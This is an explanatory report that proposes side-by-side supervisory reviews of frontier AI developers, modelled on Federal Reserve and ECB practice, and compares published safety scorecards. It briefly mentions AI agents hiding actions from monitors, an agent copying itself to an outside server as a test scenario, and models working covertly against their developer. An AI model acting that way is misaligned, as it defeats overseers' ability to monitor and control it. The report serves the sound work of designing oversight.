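# Horizontal reviews of frontier AI developers: comparing safety practices across firms

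## The proposal to review AI developers side by side

In a horizontal review, an examiner looks at one defined practice at two or more firms and asks every firm the same questions. The Federal Reserve regularly conducts such reviews of the largest American banks, and the European Central Bank runs similar ones, which it calls thematic reviews. The proposal is to review AI companies in the same way. Examiners would choose one safety practice, such as how a company protects its models from theft, study it inside several companies over the same few months, and find out which companies do it well and which do it badly. Proponents hope this would expose the laggards and that good practice would then spread.

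### Supervisors and examinations

Yellen (2015), in *Improving the Oversight of Large Financial Institutions*, a speech she gave as chair of the Federal Reserve, distinguished regulation, which is chiefly the rules that firms must follow, from supervision, which is monitoring and examining what they do from day to day. A supervisor is a public body that monitors firms continuously, sees information that the public does not, and has discretion over what to examine. Suppose a bank's internal papers show that it has doubled its lending to property developers in a year, which no rule forbids. A supervisor can still ask for the loan files next week and press for changes if it dislikes what it finds. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, treats information and discretion as the core of supervision, and argues that they suit AI because fixed rules would soon go out of date.

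Much of a supervisor's contact with a bank is monitoring, which means regular meetings and internal management reports. An examination is more formal. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, the guide to its programme for the biggest banks, an examination evaluates a firm's practices or capabilities in a particular area, and supervisory findings (written statements of a weakness that the firm must correct) generally come from examinations rather than monitoring. An examiner might pull a sample of loans and check whether the staff who approved them kept to the bank's own credit limits.

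In a firm-specific examination, the supervisor examines a single bank, perhaps because it alone does a large business in shipping loans. A horizontal examination covers several banks at once. If eight banks all use computer models to value the same sort of asset, for example, the supervisor can ask all eight the same questions about those models. According to the Federal Reserve's guide, a supervisor may prefer a firm-specific examination if the activity matters less at the other firms, or if the supervisor already understands both its own expectations and the range of practice (how firms' ways of doing the same thing vary, from weakest to strongest).

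### Where the idea comes from

The Federal Reserve created its programme for the largest banks in 2010, under the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC). The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Overview* traces the programme to the financial crisis of 2007–09, which had revealed deficiencies in the supervision of big firms. Yellen said that before the crisis the Federal Reserve had looked closely at individual firms but not closely enough at the financial system as a whole. The new programme put the largest banks under one plan. Yellen's testimony to Congress, *Supervision and regulation* (2016), described annual "horizontal" programmes that examined these firms at the same time and on the same issues, to complement the older firm-by-firm work. Eight US banks were on the list in March 2023. In 2015, the eight US bank holding companies in the programme held nearly 60 percent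 of the assets in the country's banking system.

The forest in Yellen's metaphor was the financial system, where one bank's distress can bring down another. That risk is a reason to look at banks together, whereas the reason to compare AI developers is to find out which ones are careless and what the careful ones do. Her 2015 speech also covers this second reason, saying that reviews across several firms let the Federal Reserve identify common themes and unacceptable practices. She was describing her own institution's reforms, so her account is good evidence of what the reviews were for but weaker evidence that they worked.

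The Federal Reserve, the best-known user of the method now proposed for AI, has since moved to limit it. In an April 2026 memo, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, the heads of its supervision division told staff to stop conducting horizontal reviews of large banks unless the deputy director of supervision decides that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs (Guynn and Williams, 2026). A further edition of the statement (Federal Reserve, 2026) is dated 24 September, so the April wording shows the direction of policy but may not be the latest rule.

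### Frontier developers and what they do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's post, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. A law needs a more precise definition. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover any company that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The group expects this definition to cover a handful of companies, which is about as many as are on the Federal Reserve's list.

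Most of these companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. A typical clause might say that if a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will add stronger safeguards before releasing it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these documents to September 2023 and counts twelve companies that have published one.

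Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. For example, the company's researchers might use an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little help, to write code and run experiments while customers still have an older model. Customers and outside testers may never see that use. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers internal deployment on the grounds that an internal model can reach a dangerous level of capability before the public has access to anything comparable.

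Frontier AI developers' safety practices are so new and hidden that nobody can claim to know their range well, and few expectations are settled. By the Federal Reserve's reasoning about when examining a single firm is enough, frontier AI seems to call for a horizontal review.

### Audits, evaluations, scorecards and stress tests

A horizontal review can be confused with other, similar exercises. In a horizontal review of how developers monitor the AI agents working inside their companies, the reviewer would ask each developer which internal uses the monitoring covers, who reads the alerts, how quickly they respond, and who may switch an agent off. The reviewer would then compare the developers' answers and the evidence for them.

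An auditor in the narrow sense would check one developer against its own promises. If a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will look at every alert within a day, the auditor finds out whether they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this compliance assurance and separates it from adequacy assurance, which assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. A developer that promised very little can easily pass a compliance audit. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* makes the case for auditing across the industry and expresses the hope that the system would also learn and update its standards over time. An auditor with several clients would pick up some of what a horizontal reviewer knows, but each opinion would still concern one client.

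A model evaluation tests the AI system. It can show whether an agent is able to hide its actions from a monitor, but not whether the monitor is connected everywhere the agent runs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concedes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model, although the firm's business is such testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants both evaluations of models and examinations of developers, since an evaluation can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while an examination can reveal that the developer never ran the evaluation.

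The scorecard is the method most similar to a horizontal review. Outsiders score developers' published documents using the same questions for each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* did this for the frameworks of twelve developers. On the monitoring theme, a scorecard could compare what the companies have written about their alerts, but it could not establish whether anyone reads the alerts, and its makers have no power to demand an answer.

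A stress test compares outcomes under one scenario. In the banking version, as Yellen described it in 2015, the supervisor estimates how a hypothetical recession would affect each bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The result is a number for each bank. Two banks could get the same number even if one manages its risks well and the other has been lucky with its loans, so the Federal Reserve also looked at risk management, internal controls and governance. An AI equivalent would give every developer the same imagined emergency, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server, and compare how much damage followed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance (2026)* borrows from this side of bank oversight, with buffers and coordinated responses to risks that build up at several developers together. The comparison of working practices is a separate idea that also comes from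 bank oversight.

### What others have proposed

No author appears to have set out a full horizontal programme for AI developers, with themes, common questions, a timetable and rules on what each company learns about the others, but some have proposed parts of one. Wills suggests that supervisors could spread safety practices from one developer to another, raising the minimum standard, and could find out how developers use AI themselves, but his post doesn't explain how supervisors would compare developers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on his case with lessons from finance, and focuses on why supervision should be continuous and have dedicated staff.

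Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to proposing a horizontal review. Its blueprint has an oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, that examines each developer's safety practices, and the pooled findings help to set the next round of standards. In *The Frontier Scenario*, the organisation's fictional account of the blueprint in operation, ten to twelve resident examiners review practices inside one company, while a different group of specialists tests models at every developer for a single area of risk, such as hacking. A horizontal programme would also need somebody to examine practices across the industry.

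*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes another part of a side-by-side review, a common questionnaire. Every developer would publicly answer three identically worded questions about who inside the company can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. Each answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). Answers in that form would be easy to compare, but at the first stage the companies would answer for themselves, and no examiner would go in to check.

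The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched a pledge by Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access inside a developer. On 18 September, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), called on all frontier companies to do the same and to open their practices as well as their models to evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, on terms that he thinks fall short of the pledge.

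Those agreements cover several questions at one company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models work covertly against their developer, METR will look at alignment (whether a model does as its developer intends) and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the large differences in time and access between assessors. A horizontal review examines one question at several companies. Four separate reports on OpenAI, however good, cannot show whether it is ahead of Google DeepMind or behind it.

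### The argument in five premises

The case for reviewing AI developers side by side rests on five claims:

1. A reviewer can gather comparable evidence from several developers.
2. Comparison shows weaknesses that single examinations miss.
3. Developers that the review finds to lag behind their peers then improve.
4. The practice that the review holds up as a model is good in itself.
5. Some reviewer can obtain the information and guard it.

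Safety practices are hard to compare when developers organize the same work differently. One developer may run a central security team while another leaves security to each research group, so reviewers who ask both the same question will get different kinds of answers. The Federal Reserve lets its examiners tailor the scope of a horizontal examination to a particular firm, but each adjustment makes the results slightly less comparable.

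The case for reviewing developers side by side, rather than examining each one separately as in ordinary supervision, depends entirely on the claim that comparison reveals more. The claim is plausible for a weakness that only some firms have, because an examiner who has seen only one developer's monitoring cannot tell whether a two-day delay in reading alerts is normal. It is less plausible for a weakness that all firms share. If every developer takes two days, comparison alone makes the delay look normal, and the examiner needs an outside standard to recognize the problem.

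Exposing a weakness does not by itself get it fixed. A bank must correct the weaknesses that its supervisors find and may face enforcement if it does not. An AI developer that ranks last in a voluntary review has no such obligation, though it may choose to improve before the result becomes public.

Side-by-side reviews could do harm if the leading company's practice is wrong, because laggards that copied it would spread the same mistake across the industry. In banking, Guynn and Williams guard against this by requiring staff to measure banks against supervisory expectations, the standard a supervisor holds a firm to whatever others do, and not against the best practice in the peer group. AI reviewers have little equivalent to use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* maintains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate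 to the risks. The group is campaigning for such a law, but if it is right, a reviewer today would have to fall back on a peer benchmark, a standard taken from what the other companies do. The 2025 scorecard suggests how far that benchmark could raise standards. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score only 54%, though that is three times the median.

The reviewer has to see how each company protects its models and where that protection is weak. A single office that holds such notes on every frontier developer is an obvious target for thieves. Wills lists this among the drawbacks of supervision in general, but the risk is greater for a horizontal review because its working papers would show which developer is easiest to steal from.

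## How bank supervisors carry out a cross-firm review

On 18 December 2025, the Federal Reserve released the *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), which its examiners use at the largest American banks. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement that she had sought the release for many years (Federal Reserve, 2025). Outsiders can use the manual to follow the steps of a horizontal review, from initial planning until banks have fixed the problems found, often with timing specified to the day.

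The manual dates from April 2025 and describes the method as it stood before the Federal Reserve limited horizontal reviews. It also uses the programme's old name. The Federal Reserve now calls it the GSIB programme, after the global systemically important banks it covers, and staff were still rewriting the manuals to match at the end of January 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Global Systemically Important Banks* still listed eight banks in February 2026, including Bank of America and Wells Fargo.

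### One plan for all the banks

Each bank has a dedicated supervisory team that watches it all year and handles contact with it, while other teams run programmes that each follow one subject across all the banks. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Structure and Governance* lists five of these programmes: capital, liquidity (whether a bank can find cash when it needs it), governance and controls, recovery and resolution (whether a bank could survive a severe shock or fail in an orderly way), and monitoring. The head of a dedicated team may serve for no more than five years, so that supervisors do not grow too close to their bank.

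Once a year, the programme heads submit every examination they want to carry out to one operating committee, which approves a single plan for all the banks. The Federal Reserve asks them to consider topics that a team has flagged as a growing concern, that nobody has examined recently, or on which something has gone wrong at the bank or a peer. If a cloud computing supplier failed and one bank's customers could not reach their accounts for a day, the planners could examine how all eight banks prepare for such an outage, or leave out the banks that barely use outside suppliers. Two large horizontal examinations take place every year, one on capital planning and one on liquidity, each with its own manual.

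### One team or several

In a common-team examination, the same examiners go to every bank. In a common-scope examination, a different team goes to each bank, but all the teams work to the same objectives.

The Federal Reserve suggests having a common team review all the banks when supervisors want to establish the range of practice in an activity that is new or that they know little about. An examiner who has read all eight outage plans can judge with some confidence which is the weakest. If eight separate teams review the plans, two equally good ones can look different because one examiner is strict and another is lenient.

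A common team takes longer to review all the banks and knows less about each one. A handful of specialists cannot be at eight banks in the same week, and they may not know that the person who actually runs a bank's outage plan works in a different department from the one shown on the organisation chart. With a common scope, supervisors who already know each bank can do the work, and they can review all the banks at the same time.

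The Federal Reserve advises putting both subject specialists and members of the dedicated team on every horizontal examination, and a specialist and a team member can lead it together. Planners can set one period in which examiners visit all the banks, or a longer window in which they schedule each bank separately. The longer window is easier to staff, but by the time examiners reach the last bank, the first may have changed its plan.

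A common team seems to suit frontier developers, because there are few of them and outsiders are still unfamiliar with them. A common scope would also be hard to staff, because no supervisor yet has a dedicated team for each developer.

### From the scope memo to the last day on site

Preparation begins eight to twelve weeks before the examination. The examiner in charge drafts a scope memo that lists the objectives, the questions, which examiner will answer each question, and how the team will choose its samples. For the outage review, one question might be how long a bank would need to move its payment service to another supplier. Senior programme staff meet to vet the memo at least 50 days before the examination starts. Before that meeting, the examiner in charge asks each dedicated team whether the dates clash with anything at its bank and whether the scope needs to change.

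The bank then receives a first-day letter, which the Federal Reserve now calls an entry letter. It contains the goals and dates of the examination, the examiners' names, proposed meetings and a request for documents. The dedicated team sends it at least 37 days before the examination starts, and the bank must have at least 30 days to respond. Before the examiners ask the bank further questions, the examiner in charge checks with the dedicated team whether the Federal Reserve already has the answers. In the week before the examination starts, the examiners read what the bank has sent.

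On site, examiners interview managers and test transactions by following individual cases through the bank's records to see whether staff did what the policy requires. In the outage review, they might pick five services that the bank claims it can restore within a day and ask for the records of each one's last test. They write minutes of every meeting with the bank and usually meet among themselves each week to share findings. When the fieldwork ends, they meet the bank to tell it that the work is over, raise possible concerns and clear up points of fact. If the bank thinks they have misread a document, it can say so before anyone writes a conclusion.

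### Where the comparison happens

Each examiner then writes a memo on the questions assigned to them, with a first draft due within a week, and grades each objective as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. A bank "needs improvement" if its managers are able to fix its problems but the problems are numerous or will take a concerted effort to fix. It is "unsatisfactory" if the weaknesses need immediate attention and the examiners doubt that the managers can deal with them. The grades don't depend on how other banks did, so a bank could have the best outage plan of the eight and still need improvement.

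The examiner in charge combines the memos into a summary for each bank, with a first draft due within three weeks of the end of fieldwork. In a horizontal examination, the overall lead also writes a summary across all the banks. The Federal Reserve tries to preserve disagreement during this process. Only the examiner who wrote a memo may change its conclusions, and a separate document tracks each proposed finding, with every reviewer's comment on whether to keep it. If a manager drops a finding, the record shows who dropped it and why. The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022), which covers reviews that include banks outside the top eight, also lets an examiner who feels ignored take the matter to an independent contact.

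The summaries go to a vetting meeting, where the examiners defend their proposed findings to experienced supervisors. The programme's leaders attend, as do the lead and deputy of the bank's dedicated team. According to the Federal Reserve, participants often compare similar problems at several banks to judge how serious each one is and how much risk management it calls for. For example, two banks might both need three days to switch suppliers, but supervisors can reasonably demand more of the one that thousands of smaller banks send their payments through.

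A leader of the programme and the lead of the dedicated team decide on the findings together, and they refer disagreements to more senior staff. Reviews that include banks outside the top eight have a steering group of roughly five to ten people, whose chairs seek a majority. Banks do not attend the discussions in either case. They learn the outcome, but supervisors choose whether to tell them how their plans compared with a rival's.

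### What the bank hears, and what it must do

The examiner in charge presents the results to the bank at an exit meeting, and a supervisory letter follows within 60 days after the fieldwork ends. The letter contains an overall grade and any supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve divides the findings into matters requiring attention, which the bank must correct within a reasonable time, and matters requiring immediate attention.

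The letter may also have an appendix that describes the range of practice across the banks, though several parties at the Board must review it first. If only some banks have a weakness, the programme can write to warn the others. Examiners may also pass on a good idea at the exit meeting. In the manual's sample script, an examiner mentions that many banks of similar size hold a review each time they have used their emergency funding plan. Banks must correct findings, but the examiner must explain that this idea is only a suggestion and that nobody will check whether the bank has taken it up.

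After a finding, the bank fixes the problem, its internal auditors confirm the fix, and examiners then verify it. For a less urgent finding, the examiners may rely on the auditors' work if they have judged the audit department effective and have read its papers. For the most serious findings, they must do their own tests. A simple check takes one to three examiners about two weeks. If the fix has not worked, the finding stays open, the bank must submit a new plan, and the Federal Reserve can move the finding to a more urgent class or take enforcement action.

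At the end of the year, supervisors use the results in setting three ratings for each bank, on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A horizontal examination can change a rating. The head of the dedicated team presents the ratings to the bank's board.

Preparation and the letter together take about four to five months, not counting the fieldwork. An AI developer could release a new model in that time, so a review focused on a particular model might be out of date before the letter arrived. A review of how the developer decides which models to monitor would still be useful after the release.

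Supervisors who want to learn about a practice without judging it can choose a lighter exercise, which the Federal Reserve calls a topical study. They meet several banks, gather information and describe the range of practice, but they issue no findings, and bank managers see the results only if the chair of the operating committee agrees. Supervisors may also need the chair's approval to ask two or more banks identical questions within a year. A first review of AI developers could take this form, but the companies would learn little from it unless the reviewers shared the results.

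### The 2011 review of bankers' pay

The Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011) is a public account of one complete horizontal review. Before the financial crisis, some banks based bonuses on the revenue an employee brought in during the year. A loan officer could earn more from a risky loan than from a safe one, even though the losses might come years later. In 2009 the Federal Reserve proposed guidance that would require banks to take account of risk when setting pay, and late that year it began to review how large banks were paying their staff. The review covered 25 banks: 16 American ones, including Goldman Sachs and American Express, and the US operations of nine foreign ones, including Deutsche Bank and UBS.

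More than 150 people from the Federal Reserve and other agencies took part, including examiners, economists and lawyers. Some worked in special on-site teams and others belonged to the permanent team at each bank, so the review mixed the common-team and common-scope approaches. They read the banks' internal pay documents and each bank's assessment of itself against the guidance. They met senior executives and the directors who set pay. At a number of banks they also examined pay on trading desks and in mortgage lending, to see how the policies worked at lower levels.

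When the review began, no bank had a well-developed strategy for adjusting bonuses to the risks that employees took. Many already deferred part of each bonus for some years, especially for senior staff, but few reduced the deferred part if the employee's decisions turned out badly. No bank had systematically worked out which employees could put the bank at risk. Some counted only people who could commit very large sums (the Federal Reserve's example is $1 billion of the bank's capital). A threshold like that leaves out mortgage sellers, who each handle small amounts but can do great damage as a group.

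The Federal Reserve did not accept a practice merely because it was common. Most of the banks had clawbacks, which let them take back pay after misconduct or a restatement of the accounts, but the reviewers concluded that these did little to balance incentives, since most bad risks involve neither. The reviewers also noticed, as no examiner at a single bank could have, that banks whose risk managers took a large part in designing the pay system tended to make faster progress than banks where risk managers played a marginal, informal role.

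Each bank received its own assessment and had to write a plan to correct its weaknesses, which it revised after supervisors commented. The Federal Reserve expected banks to make significant progress in 2010, substantially conform to the guidance by the end of 2011 and fully conform after that. Most banks still had to write rules for managers who use their judgement to adjust bonuses, and all of them had to improve how they cut deferred pay after losses. Each bank could choose its own methods as long as they produced the right incentives.

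The Federal Reserve judged that every bank had made progress by October 2011, when senior executives had on average more than 60 percent of their incentive pay deferred. The review's contribution is hard to measure because the guidance was new, Congress had ordered the agencies to write a rule on bankers' pay, international bodies had published their own standards, and there were no similar banks outside the review for comparison. The Federal Reserve claimed only that the review had partly spurred the changes.

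The public report does not rank the banks or say which were behind. The Federal Reserve explained that practices differed across business lines and were changing so fast that a snapshot of individual banks could mislead. The law firm Davis Polk said the findings were in "highly general terms". A bank outside the sample could learn from the report what good practice looked like, but an investor could not use it to identify the weaker banks.

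### The European Central Bank's climate review

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area directly and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities. In November 2020 it published a guide with 13 expectations on how banks should manage risks from climate change and environmental damage, such as those on mortgages for houses in a flood plain. In 2021 it asked banks to assess themselves against the guide. In the 2022 thematic review, supervisors went further and checked whether the banks had sound practices and were using them.

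The review covered 186 banks, 107 supervised directly by the ECB and 79 smaller ones supervised by national authorities. The banks answered a questionnaire and supplied internal documents as evidence. Each bank's own supervisors then assessed its material using a shared method, which in the Federal Reserve's terms made this a common scope review. This approach was almost unavoidable, because no single team could have examined 186 banks within the year.

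The ECB published the overall results in November 2022 as *Walking the talk*. About 85 percent of the banks had at least basic practices in most areas, but 96 percent had blind spots in identifying their risks, such as an overlooked industry or region. The ECB could see that nearly all of them fell short because it compared them with its guide as well as with each other.

Each bank under direct supervision received a feedback letter, which listed 25 shortcomings on average. The ECB then set staged deadlines, giving banks until March 2023 to complete a proper assessment of their climate and environmental risks and until the end of 2023 to build those risks into their governance, strategy and risk management. They had until the end of 2024 to meet all the remaining expectations, including those on stress testing. The order makes sense because a bank needs to know which of its loans are exposed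 to floods before it can write a sensible policy on them. More than 30 banks also received binding requirements as part of their annual supervisory review.

Along with the results, the ECB published a collection of good practices it had observed at banks of various sizes and types. This was partly an answer to banks that called the expectations unrealistic, since some of their peers were already meeting them. Banks that had not taken part could also read the collection.

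When banks missed the first deadline, the ECB issued binding decisions under which any bank that still failed to comply would owe a penalty for each day of delay. In November 2025 it announced a penalty of €187,650 for the Spanish bank Abanca, three years after the review and more than two and a half years after the original deadline. The sum is small for a bank, but the maximum penalty rises with a bank's turnover, so larger banks can face much larger penalties.

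An earlier ECB thematic review examined whether 25 banks could add up their exposures quickly and correctly across all their departments. If a large borrower collapses, for instance, a bank should be able to find out within hours how much that borrower owes it in total. The ECB reported in 2018 that none of the banks had fully implemented the 2013 international principles on risk data. It was still explaining its expectations in a new guide in 2024, so a clear finding about every bank in a sample does not guarantee that they will fix the problem quickly.

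In all three reviews, the supervisors had a written standard to hold the banks to. They used the comparison to learn how banks were trying to meet it and how far each had got. Reviewers of AI developers could copy the questionnaires, memos and vetting meetings fairly easily, but they would have to write most of the standard themselves.

| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank | What they share |
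|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Usually some or all of the eight largest US banks; 25 banks in the pay review | 186 banks in the climate review; 25 in the risk-data review | Several banks, one topic and common questions |
| Publication | Usually none; a general report on the pay review | Overall results and a collection of good practices for the climate review | Individual feedback goes privately to each bank |
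| Follow-up | Findings that examiners verify, effects on ratings, and enforcement if needed | Staged deadlines, binding requirements, and daily penalties if needed | The supervisor can compel a bank to correct a weakness |

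## What can be compared from published documents

Bank supervisors compare internal papers that every bank has to hand over. Nobody can demand the same of all the frontier developers, so most people who have tried to compare them have read what the companies publish. The first premise, that a reviewer can gather comparable evidence from several developers, is most likely to hold for these documents, because they are free, they cover much the same subjects, and a reader can assess each one using the same questions.

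### A checklist

The simplest comparison is a checklist of what each document contains. METR chose nine elements and recorded which appeared in each of the twelve safety frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve companies describe safeguards against misuse of a released model, some form of oversight, and plans to update the document. Eleven describe how they will protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine explain when they would hold back a release, eight explain when they would stop developing a model, and only seven promise tests that draw out everything a model can do.

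METR also lists the dangers that each company covers. Google DeepMind covered five, including harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers. Meta covered two, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Anyone can check a difference like this in a few minutes, and a company can hardly claim that outsiders have misunderstood it.

Checking only whether a company addresses a topic can hide the difference between three pages of detail and one sentence. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that describe how they protect their model weights. But SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gave xAI 0% on the same subject because xAI had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

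### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI set out to measure how strong the commitments are. For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong.
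- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk.
- Risk treatment covers its safeguards.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Within each dimension, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria that it thought mattered most.

SaferAI gives each company a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One criterion is whether the company has defined the most risk it is willing to accept. The company could state a number of deaths for biological risks and a sum of money for cyberattacks, or at least describe a scenario it would not tolerate. A company that promises only to avoid "severe" harm scores low. SaferAI also gives lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will", because the first wording leaves the company free not to act.

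One researcher initially assessed three dimensions and another assessed governance. Two more then checked the assessments for consistency across companies. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, so a company that disputes a score can find the exact passage used to support it.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall score |
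|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
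| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all peers combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

SaferAI calculated the last row by taking the highest score any company earned on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights. The gap between this row and the median is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 22. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, which have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, but that perhaps nobody yet knows how to estimate the risk from a frontier model. If so, a reviewer who passed good ideas from one developer to another could improve governance a lot but risk analysis much less.

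On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than the best-known developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the only one with a formal risk committee of managers, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. SaferAI warns that a company with weaker models may find such promises easier to make, because it is under less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

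No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Even a company that copied every leading practice would fall short on both, which is one reason the best score among peers may still be poor.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The fourth and latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies, including four that have no safety framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. SaferAI left out companies without a published framework because it had nothing to score, so its median does not describe them.

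The institute uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety, which means planning for AI that might match or exceed human abilities. Its staff gather evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, news reports and tests of the models. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then give letter grades in the domains they know best. They share a grading scale but have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

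Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety.

Unlike SaferAI's study, the index also uses a common questionnaire. In April 2026 the institute sent each company 35 questions about matters on which little is public, such as whistleblower protection, outside testing and internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. In its reply, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so the institute could not tell whether OpenAI was better or worse than the rest.

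Asking companies the same question does not guarantee comparable answers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. xAI ticked "no". OpenAI ticked "yes", named METR, Apollo Research and several other testers, and described what each had examined. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also ticked "yes", but explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. A bank examiner would have asked Zhipu for the contracts, but the institute could only publish the company's answer.

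A few of the indicators measure a company's opinions or its cooperation with the institute more than its safety work. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could protect its models very well and still score poorly on both.

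### Where the graders disagree

Five developers appear in both SaferAI's study and the 2026 index. Both sets of graders ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, but they differed on Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Google DeepMind scored well ahead of Meta in the index. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

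According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the difference arises because SaferAI looked only at formal commitments. Meta described in some detail how its models might contribute to a catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind more often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also give credit for published research and for model cards, the reports that companies issue about individual models. Google DeepMind does plenty of safety research, so it does better on those scorecards than on SaferAI's.

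Reviews that use the same indicators can still rank companies differently. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own panel assigned the grades, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Some companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, but reviewers who choose their own weights could easily have reversed a one-point lead even if the text were identical, so neither ranking deserves much trust.

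The graders disagree more about how good the companies are in absolute terms. Without an agreed standard, scores depend heavily on who wrote the questions. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, which most readers would consider respectable, while SaferAI gave an earlier version 34%, which most would consider a failure. SaferAI deliberately sets a demanding standard, based on what an airline or a nuclear plant would have to show. Microsoft's scores are even further apart. SaferAI gave it 18%, while the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in an earlier review of companies' safety policies, gave it 75% and called its security controls excellent. The Leverhulme Centre looked at more than a framework and asked whether Microsoft was following recommended practices for AI companies.

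Experts on the same panel can disagree. The institute's reviewers found almost no information about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some concluded that there was nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The institute publishes the average grade and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a D reflects agreement or a split between a B and an F. The Federal Reserve's examiners also disagree in private, but they have a vetting meeting where they debate their differences.

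Agreement between scorecards can also mislead. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published ratings on the same day in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) noted that the two were in line with each other. The ratings were not independent, however, because the institute's report included SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks.

### Promises and practice

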